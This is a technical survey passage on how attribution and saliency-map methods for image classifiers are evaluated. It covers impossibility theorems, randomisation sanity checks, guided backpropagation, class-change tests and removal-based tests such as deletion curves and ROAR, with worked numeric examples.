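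Han and colleagues also propose a criterion for choosing between methods, which they call model recovery. If the network is a weighted sum, the method should return its weights. For f = 3a + b, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad return (3, 1) and pass. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME and occlusion return the weights multiplied by the image, which is (0.3, 0.9) when a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and fail. For continuous inputs such as pixel brightness, they therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or continuous LIME. They also accept Integrated Gradients and gradient times input if both omit the multiplication by the image.

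This criterion favours marginal response from the start. Someone who wants to know where the score of 1.2 came from needs (0.3, 0.9), so failing the test doesn't make a method worse for that purpose. A stronger objection, from Han and colleagues, is that methods that only switch pixels on and off can miss what happens in between. Suppose the score is sin(2πx), where x is the pixel's brightness, and the pixel is mid-grey, at 0.5. The score is 0 both there and at black, so occlusion gives the pixel zero, although darkening it to 0.25 would raise the score to 1. Integrated Gradients with a black reference also gives zero, because completeness makes its result equal the difference between the same two scores.

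### When a complete method is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that an Integrated Gradients map can be no better than guessing for predicting what would happen if the image changed slightly. People often use the maps for this purpose. The result covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

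"Complete" is defined as before, except that the average score replaces the reference score when there are several references. "Linear" means that the method's attributions for a sum of functions are the sum of its attributions for each function, even if the network is not linear. If the class score is a sum of functions of single pixels, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), a linear method gives pixel i the attribution it would get from g_i alone.

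Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of a map as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attribution map and has to decide between two claims about the network, such as "brightening this pixel by up to 0.1 raises the score" and "brightening it by up to 0.1 lowers the score". The test has two success rates, the lowest for any network where the first claim is true and the lowest for any network where the second is true. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent for both, and always choosing the first claim gives 100 and 0, so the rates add up to 100 per cent either way. They prove that no test based on a complete and linear method can achieve a higher total.

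The one-pixel classifiers f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = min(2x, 2 − 3x) show why. A ReLU network can compute f₂ as 2x − ReLU(5x − 2). The pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the reference is black.

| | Score at black | Score at 0.5 | Integrated Gradients | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Brightening the pixel to 0.6 raises the score of f₁ by 0.1 and lowers that of f₂ by 0.3, but the maps are identical. If a user who sees an attribution of 0.5 chooses "raises" with probability p, the user is right with probability p for f₁ and 1 − p for f₂, and these add up to 1 for any p.

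The same construction works for an image with many pixels if the score is a sum of such functions. Linearity lets us treat each pixel separately, and completeness fixes its attribution at g_i(x_i) − g_i(0). Neither property restricts the slope of g_i near x_i. The function can therefore behave in any way near x_i, and its slope elsewhere between 0 and x_i can be chosen to keep the attribution the same. The model class only needs to include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent.

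Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. This is misleading, because Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear. The theorem shows that these two properties do not guarantee that a map is informative about the network's behaviour near the image. It does not show that the attribution of 0.5 is wrong, since both classifiers' scores would fall by exactly 0.5 if the pixel turned black.

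### Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. For f = 3a + b, the derivatives add up to 4 while the score is 1.2. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for f₁ and −3 for f₂, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, but how small they must be depends on the network. For the ripple function x + 0.1 sin(100x), brightening a black pixel by 0.047 is too large a change.

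SmoothGrad isn't complete either, because it also averages derivatives without multiplying them by a change in the image. LIME's weights don't always add up to the change in score. If the score is 1 when three regions are all visible and 0 otherwise, a fit that weights every mask equally gives each region 0.25, for a total of 0.75 instead of 1. So the theorem doesn't apply to either method, but that doesn't make them reliable.

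The evidence on SmoothGrad and LIME comes from experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, who tested them alongside other methods on neural networks trained on real data. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to complete methods, but the experiments cover only certain networks and questions. A user who cares about much smaller changes could get better results from a gradient.

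### Do worst cases matter in practice?

The theorem concerns worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training may give real networks structure that the theorem does not account for, so networks trained on photographs may not contain functions as awkward as f₂. They also analyse an average case, but any average depends on which networks one considers likely. Their image experiments are better evidence that the problem affects real networks, because they used trained networks and the maps still did little better than guessing.

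A user could rely on the reply only if they knew the network's structure. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation of a complex function, such as a deep network, reveals nothing definite about the function without a further assumption, for example that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

A small calculation shows how such an assumption helps. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 3, and we know that the derivative changes by at most 10 for each unit of brightness. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 must then raise the score by between 0.25 and 0.35. The ripple function's derivative can change by as much as 1,000 per unit. The same calculation then allows anything from a fall of 4.7 to a rise of 5.3, so we can't tell from the derivative which direction the score will move. Users rarely know such a limit for their network,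 although training with a smoother activation function makes a low limit more plausible.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to start from a concrete task, because "understanding the model" is not well defined without one. One of their examples is checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. A user can often answer such a specific question by running the network on altered images, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can outperform complete and linear methods.

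Suppose an engineer wants to know whether brightening a patch by up to 0.1 ever lowers the score. If at least 5 per cent of the possible increases lower it, the probability that 60 increases chosen at random include none of them is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. This test takes 60 forward passes, roughly as much computation as one SmoothGrad map, and requires no assumption about the network's smoothness.

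However, the engineer must already know which patch to query. Repeating the query for every pixel in a 224-by-224 image would take about 3 million passes. The engineer can still use an attribution map to pick a few candidates, then confirm or reject them with direct queries.

### Which output to explain

The theorems so far apply to a given function f. Most methods explain the logit of one class, usually because a probability also depends on the other classes. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the predicted probabilities do not determine the gradient of a logit.

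The argument uses a property of softmax. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by e^{h(x)}, and this factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of h, which could be anything.

Suppose two classes have logits 2x and x, where x is the brightness of one pixel. Subtracting 2x from both logits gives 0 and −x. This changes the gradient of the first logit from 2 to 0 but leaves the probability of the first class at 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The table gives the gradients at x = 1, where this probability is 73 per cent.

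| Output | Gradient with logits 2x and x | Gradient with logits 0 and −x |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | 2 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the first class | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| First logit minus second logit | 1 | 1 |

Methods that make larger changes have the same problem. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients and occlusion both attribute 2 to the pixel for the first logit in one network and 0 in the other. Grad-CAM has it too. In the earlier example, the feature map for cat faces had a weight of −0.4 for "dog", so it disappeared from the dog map. If the network averages its feature maps and feeds them into a linear layer, adding 0.5 to that map's weight for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the weight for "dog" to 0.1, so the cat's face appears in the dog map. Han and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to exclude Grad-CAM from their framework, but it applies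 equally to logit gradients, which they include.

A log-probability does not have this problem. Its gradient is

∇ log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j,

where f_j is the logit of class j and p_j its probability. This is the same as averaging the differences ∇f_i − ∇f_j with weights p_j, so the most probable rivals count most. The drawback is that the gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. At x = 10 in the example, it is about 0.00005. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise, such as that from random variation in training, can easily dominate such small values. With SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, the altered images on which the network is least certain also have the most influence on the average.

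The difference between two logits avoids both problems. Its gradient stays at 1 in the example however confident the network is. The resulting map explains why the network scores one class above another, such as "greyhound" above "whippet", so it depends on the class used for comparison. Computing the gradient takes no extra passes, since backpropagation can start with 1 at the first class and −1 at the second.

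Neither of these outputs removes rapid fluctuations. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a log-probability can contain the same kind of ripple as a logit.

It is less clear how much the choice of output matters in ordinary networks. Training settles on one set of logits, and their gradients often highlight sensible parts of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also roughly measures how typical the image is of its class. If so, the gradient of the dog logit shows which changes would make the image more typical of dogs, and these may differ from the changes that would better distinguish it from a cat.

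They tested the idea by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network to make its logits behave more like such a measure, another to make them behave less like one, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest gradients by the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the first and third networks identified unimportant pixels best, and those from the second did worst. The first and third networks' gradients even identified the pixels unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did.

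These results fit the hypothesis, but training the first network also penalised large gradients, so its smoothness could partly explain them. Encouraging the logits to measure typicality reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent, while penalising gradients alone reduced it to 76.6 per cent. Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding logit gradients or, failing that, using them only with networks trained in one of these two ways. For an existing network, explaining a log-probability or a difference between classes is easier than retraining. A logit is still the right output to explain if the application uses it directly, for example by raising an alarm when it passes a threshold.

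## Visual inspection, randomised models and changed classes

A map that outlines the object in a picture is persuasive because it matches what a person would point to, whether or not the network used the object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* illustrates this using an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or a class. For three ImageNet photographs, the detector's output closely resembled the maps of some explanation methods and seemed to pick out the parts of the image that matter for the class.

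A map that misses the object is sometimes more useful, because it can point to a fault in the network. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) looked for images that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly and confidently even though the highest score in the Grad-CAM map lay outside the object. In some photographs labelled "person", the map highlighted a horse or a motorbike. The network also predicted "person" for a photograph that contained only a motorbike. This error is the main evidence of a fault, because the maps alone could have been wrong.

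### What people can tell from a map

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods on people who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. Each survey had 24 questions and drew about 20 to 25 responses. In the first experiment, participants saw a photograph of an animal and four maps, one for each of the network's four highest-scoring classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. They were right 43.9 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 31.7 per cent with the plain gradient and 22.2 per cent with Integrated Gradients, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

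Even with the best method, people chose the wrong map more often than the right one. The task also favours maps that cover the animal, even if the network recognised the animal by its surroundings.

In the other two experiments, participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. Their average ratings of how well the maps justified the network's mistakes ranged only from 3.11 to 3.38, with standard deviations above 1, so the ranking means little. When they judged whether maps of the same bird species highlighted similar parts, FullGrad, which also uses the gradients of the network's biases, came first with 4.51 and Grad-CAM came last with 3.22. However, maps that look consistent do not necessarily help people tell classes apart, since participants had identified the true class from FullGrad's maps only 23.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

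None of these experiments measured whether maps help people predict or correct a classifier, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a 2020 user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, cited by Samuel and colleagues, maps helped people predict a network's output. HIVE, a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues cited in *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025), found that visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong.

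### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two tests that do not rely on visual judgement. Both compare the saliency map from a normally trained network with the map from a network that has lost what it learned.

The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. The cascading version randomises the top layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the pixels, which took 17 stages for Inception v3. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. If a method's map depends on what the network has learned, the map should change when the weights are randomised.

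The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. The researchers trained it to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, which it can reach by memorising the labels, but it does no better than chance on new images. If a map is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it cannot depend on the real relationship between images and labels.

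The researchers compared pairs of maps using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. The fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps. To see what a low value looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images against random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

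| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes somewhat, but still covers most of the digit |

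SmoothGrad also changed substantially in the label test. Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test along with guided backpropagation, which supplies its fine detail. For a network that estimated age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map whether the weights were trained or completely random.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results because both multiply by the image. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1. A trained network has gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −1 at these pixels, so gradient times input gives 0, 0, 1.8 and −1. A random network has gradients of −2, 1, −1 and 2, which give 0, 0, −0.9 and 2. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 with signs and 0.78 with absolute values. The two pixels with the largest absolute scores are the same for both networks.

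With Inception v3, the signed correlation also fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map after several more stages of randomisation. Some of this similarity is correct, because a black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline in any network. The test is therefore stricter on these methods than it first appears, but it shows that a recognisable object in their maps is not evidence of what the network learned.

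Edges can also appear in the plain gradient map of an untrained network. Take a row of pixels with a brightness of 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Each unit of a simple network adds its own pixel and the one to the right, subtracts the one to the left, and applies a ReLU. The class score is the sum of all the units. Every unit is active except the one at the first dark pixel, where the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. Away from the edge, every pixel has a derivative of 1. The last bright pixel has a derivative of 2, and the first two dark pixels have 0. These derivatives are exact, but the map marks the edge because the pattern of active units changes there, which can happen with an arbitrary filter.

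### Why guided backpropagation reproduces the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation roughly reconstructs the input image. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. If y_j is the j-th patch of the image, w_i the i-th filter and V_ij the weight that connects the two to the class score, the score is

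S = Σ_i Σ_j V_ij · ReLU(w_i · y_j).

For each patch, the plain gradient adds up V_ij w_i over the active filters, which are those with w_i · y_j > 0. The random weights V_ij are positive as often as negative, so the filters tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative V_ij, so the active filters no longer cancel. A filter is active only if it resembles the patch more than it resembles the patch's negative, and the average of such filters points in the direction of the patch itself. If the filter weights are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation c, this average is

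c · √(2/π) · y_j / ‖y_j‖.

If c = 1 and a patch has two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.8, the average active filter is about (0.48, 0.64), which has the same proportions as the patch. Adding the patches back together gives an approximate copy of the image. One reason it isn't exact is that the formula divides by the length of y_j, so faint patches come out as strong as bright ones. Neither the class nor the particular random weights affect the result.

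The argument holds only if there are enough filters for the average to settle. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 are sufficient for filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours. In their experiments, a random network with 256 larger filters already gave a recognisable image of a cat. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes the whole image as input, gave only noise with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, it did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The small patches that convolutional networks use are therefore part of the reason the images are recognisable. Deconvolution gave noise in the same random network, but it gave a recognisable image after they added max-pooling, which passes on mainly the active filters.

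In a trained network, the reconstruction is partial. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more. This filtering makes the map look selective, but the map hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to its last block of convolutional layers and randomised the layers above. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry, so it depends on some of the weights, but little on those that turn features into a decision.

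They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives another reason why some backward rules ignore the class. A backward pass multiplies the signal by one matrix per layer. If the matrices have no negative entries, their product approaches a matrix of rank 1 under certain conditions, so every starting signal approaches a multiple of the same map. Suppose each layer turns a signal (p, q) into (2p + q, p + 2q). After five layers, a signal of (1, 0) for one class becomes (122, 121) and a signal of (0, 1) for another becomes (121, 122), so the two maps differ by less than 1 per cent.

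This proof applies to rules that keep only positive weights, such as one version of LRP. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out that guided backpropagation does not meet this condition, because it clips negative signals but still multiplies by negative weights. The reconstruction argument therefore explains guided backpropagation's failure better.

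### Objections to the randomisation tests

The results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape, another learned to name the digit, and a third had random weights. For the trained networks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those for the random network. Both methods passed, so the paper finds no reason to prefer either one based on this kind of test.

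This does not contradict Nie and colleagues. Training on the digit alone can teach the convolutional layers to ignore the shape, and guided backpropagation would then leave the shape out of its partial copy of the image. The method can show which of several well-separated objects a network responds to, yet give nearly the same map for every class within that network. Most photographs in ImageNet have one main object, so a trained network and a random one may respond to the same place.

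The choice of similarity measure also matters. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did, although *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* passes Grad-CAM and fails guided backpropagation. The paper sets no threshold for a pass. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, also object that *Sanity Checks* draws its conclusions from a few images. They propose counting a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. For a whole collection, they average 1 − SSIM over all layers and images, and a method passes if the average is at least 0.01.

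An explicit rule makes results easier to compare, but this one is lenient. The threshold comes from a study in which people compared high- and low-quality versions of photographs and rated the similarity as excellent when SSIM was above 0.99, so a barely visible change is enough to pass. The averaging can also hide failures. If randomising one layer out of ten gives an SSIM of 0.8 and the other nine leave the map unchanged, the average change (1 − SSIM) is 0.02, twice the threshold of 0.01. Sriram and Conati also have a stricter rule for single images, which requires a change for every layer.

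Noisy methods have an advantage under any of these measures. A program that fills the map with new random numbers each time would get a similarity near zero and pass. A SmoothGrad map averaged over too few noisy copies also scores better because of its sampling error.

A randomised network also keeps some useful properties of the original. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that the architecture alone gives a network useful ways of representing images. When layers are randomised cumulatively from the top down, the lower layers also stay trained until the late stages. Suppose Grad-CAM combines two feature maps that are active only in the top left cell, with values of 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give that cell a score of 1.6, and random weights of 0.1 and 0.4 give it 1.4. After scaling for display, the two Grad-CAM maps are identical, even though Grad-CAM has used the network in both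 cases, because both scores depend on that one cell.

Passing a randomisation test shows that the map depends on the model, but not that it ranks the pixels correctly. For example, suppose a method reverses the ranking of the plain gradient map, so that the least responsive pixel gets the highest score. This method highlights the wrong pixels, but it does exactly as well as the original on rank correlation. Reversing the maps from both before and after randomisation leaves the correlation between them unchanged. The tests are more useful for ruling methods out. If guided backpropagation gives the same map before and after the top layers are randomised, it cannot help an engineer find a fault in those layers.

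### Changing the class

A simpler test leaves the network unchanged and computes the map for another class. Li and colleagues compared the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest scores on two photograph collections, using ResNet-50 and VGG16. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the two maps, where 1 means they are the same apart from scale and brightness.

| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
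|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
| Plain gradient | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

Contrastive excitation backpropagation passes a signal back through only the positive connections, then subtracts a map of the evidence against the class. For occlusion and RISE, the maps for the two classes are negatively correlated, so they tend to highlight opposite parts of the image.

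The value for guided backpropagation agrees with the theory and is hard to justify, since the two classes usually have little in common. The intermediate values are harder to interpret. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. Suppose the gradients for two classes over three pixels are (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), with a correlation of −1. Adding a function with gradient (5, 0, −5) to both logits gives (6, 0, −6) and (4, 0, −4), with a correlation of 1. A correlation of about 0.5 may therefore come from a function shared by all the logits that does not affect the decision.

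Williamson and colleagues made the test harder by comparing the two classes with the highest scores. For each network, they took 1,000 images, kept those the network classified correctly, and measured what share of the top 5 per cent of pixels the two classes' maps had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent. They tested Grad-CAM, four variants that weight the feature maps differently, and their own method, CASE. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet, where a value below 0.05 is a pass.

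| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | **< 0.0001** | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | **0.018** | **< 0.0001** | 1 | **< 0.0001** |
| AblationCAM | 1 | **< 0.0001** | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | 1 |
| CASE | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |

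Grad-CAM fails on three of the four networks here, although its correlation was close to zero in Li and colleagues' test. The choice of classes probably explains much of the difference. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring class was "cat" and the lowest was "bed", which occupy different parts of the picture. The two leading classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, so much of the evidence for both may lie in the same place. A high overlap is therefore not necessarily an error, but it means that the map cannot show why the network scored one breed above the other.

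The pass mark is also low, because two random selections of 5 per cent of the pixels would overlap by only about 5 per cent, and a p-value doesn't measure the size of the overlap. ScoreCAM passed on ResNet, yet the paper's examples from a ResNet include ScoreCAM maps that are empty or look identical for both classes.

CASE is designed to remove the overlap. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen one, averages their gradients at the final feature maps, and removes the part of the chosen class's gradient that points in the direction of this average. Suppose the gradient for a terrier is 3 for a "fur" feature and 1 for an "ear shape" feature, and the average for the confused classes is 2 and 0. CASE leaves 0 for fur and 1 for ear shape. Subtracting the average, as in a difference of logits, would leave 1 for each. CASE therefore discards fur completely,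 even though fur raises the terrier's score more than it raises the others'. On VGG, covering the pixels chosen by ScoreCAM or LayerCAM lowered the network's confidence more than covering those chosen by CASE, so distinctive pixels aren't always the ones with the most influence.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. Every method passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues used its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. Only CASE and ScoreCAM passed when they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all channels are active. Users can run the same check on their own network by computing a second map at the same layer for the runner-up class and comparing the top pixels. If these are nearly the same, the map may still show where the evidence for both classes lies, but the difference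 between their logits is a better choice for explaining the decision between them.

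## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

Removal tests check whether a map ranks the pixels correctly, which randomisation tests can't do. They overwrite the highest-scoring pixels with a fill and measure how the network's output changes. They work on any image because they don't require knowing in advance which pixels matter. Their weakness is that the fill also affects the output, and different fills favour different methods.

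### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows the network's class score as pixels in the original image are replaced with the fill, starting with those the map scores highest. If the map ranks the pixels well, the class score falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve shows the score as pixels are restored in the same order, starting from an image made only of fill or from a blurred copy. Here a large area is good. Sarpong and Commey credit both curves to Petsiuk and colleagues, who also introduced RISE.

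Take an image of four patches, where the class score is the sum of each patch's brightness multiplied by its weight.

| Patch | Weight (gradient) | Brightness | Contribution against black |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |

Gradient times input ranks an image's four patches A, B, C, D. Blackening them in that order lowers the class score from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 3.75 if the whole image has a width of 1. The plain gradient ranks them D, B, A, C, which lowers the score from 10 to 9, 6, 2 and 0 and gives an area of 5.5. A random order would average 5, so the plain gradient, which measures marginal response, does worse than a random order on this test.

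For a weighted sum like this one, the insertion area is always 10 minus the deletion area, so the insertion curve adds no information. In a nonlinear network, the two curves can lead to different conclusions. For example, if either of two patches is enough to keep the score high, the deletion curve stays high until the test removes both, while the insertion curve jumps as soon as the test restores one.

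The insertion and deletion tests disagree in results from Gu and colleagues. On one set of ImageNet photographs, starting a greedy search from TRACE's regions improved the insertion area for a ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142. The search looked for regions that produce a high probability when only they are visible, which is also what insertion measures. A high insertion score is therefore weaker evidence for such a search than for a gradient method, which doesn't optimise for that score.

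Two other scores use correlations. Faithfulness estimate replaces one pixel or small group at a time, starting from the intact image each time, and correlates the attribution scores with the resulting falls in the class score. In the example, gradient times input gets a perfect 1 with a black fill and the plain gradient gets −0.63. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of pixels of a fixed size. It computes

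corr(Σ_{i∈U} R_i, S(x) − S(x_U)),

where R_i is the attribution of pixel i, U is the set of replaced pixels and x_U is the image after the replacement. Because it removes pixels together, it can detect effects that single removals miss. Neither score changes if someone doubles every attribution, so they do not check whether the attributions have the right size, as infidelity does.

### Lost information or an unfamiliar image

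All of these scores have the same confound. The class score may fall because the image has lost the evidence for the class, or because the altered image is out of distribution and the network handles it badly.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

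A steep deletion curve is therefore weak evidence that a map highlights the sensitive pixels. In the same experiments, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work when the network was not retrained, because accuracy fell quickly no matter which pixels were removed.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, and replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the mean colour. They then train a new ResNet-50 from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with the same fill, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones don't, so lower accuracy indicates a better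 attribution method.

The study used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). It compared each method with a random ranking of the pixels and a ranking from a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither ranking depends on the network. The study trained five networks on each altered data set, about 2,700 in total.

| Ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation | Worse than random at every level, and no better than the edge filter |
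| The same three maps, squared | Slightly better than random |
| SmoothGrad | Worse than random, and for the first two methods worse than a single map |
| SmoothGrad-squared, VarGrad | Far better than random and the edge filter |

The three single-map methods differed little on all three data sets. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the gap between the best and the worst was 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

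The sign of the scores probably explains part of the result. Squaring the single maps, so that strongly negative pixels are removed early instead of last, improved them slightly. Squaring does not explain the much larger lead of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which combine several noisy copies of the image without letting opposite derivatives cancel.

Hooker and colleagues also noticed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. They did not explain why this happens or why it helps.

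The reverse test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. All the methods produced similar accuracies in this test, so it is of little use for choosing between them.

### What retraining measures

The main objection to ROAR is that it evaluates new networks instead of the one the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that the result mainly indicates which features matter in the data set.

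An experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining also illustrates this objection. They created data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

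However, the original model does use the twelve features. All 16 features share a source of noise, and a least-squares fit gives weight to the twelve uninformative ones to cancel it. Removing them harms the original model because the noise is no longer cancelled, whereas a retrained model can cancel it using the other four. ROAR correctly shows that a model trained on this data can do without the twelve features, but it does not show that the original model relied on them.

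Redundancy has a similar effect. If a bird's beak and feet both identify its species and the original network uses only the beak, an accurate map highlights the beak. A new network trained on images without the beak can learn to use the feet, so accuracy hardly changes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but expect accuracy to fall sharply once every redundant copy is gone, which is one reason they test several levels of removal. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

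*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues. If a map outlines a heron precisely, removing those pixels leaves a heron-shaped hole. The new network may recognise the species from that shape, in which case the map gets a poor result because it was precise.

### ROAR favours smooth maps

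In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) examined how the shape of the removed area affects the result. They removed either random scattered pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from images in CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
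|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

When the test removes the highlighted pixels, a rectangle does far better as an "explanation" than scattered pixels, even though neither choice uses the network. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot recover the inside of a large hole.

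Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before running ROAR. A slight Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets. Replacing each score with the highest score in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood lowered it in 74. Many of the differences were small. Grad-CAM gave no clear result, probably because its maps are already smooth.

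Blurring a map uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add information about the network. In the notation of information theory,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

where X is the image, Z stands for the network and the explanation method, A is the original map and Ã the blurred one. I is mutual information, which here measures how much the map reveals about Z when the image is known. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR result is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map.

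A blurred map contains no new information, but it may still rank the pixels better if the blur averages out random errors in the scores. Some of the 76 improvements could therefore be genuine. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias, because they contain no information about the network that a blur could bring out.

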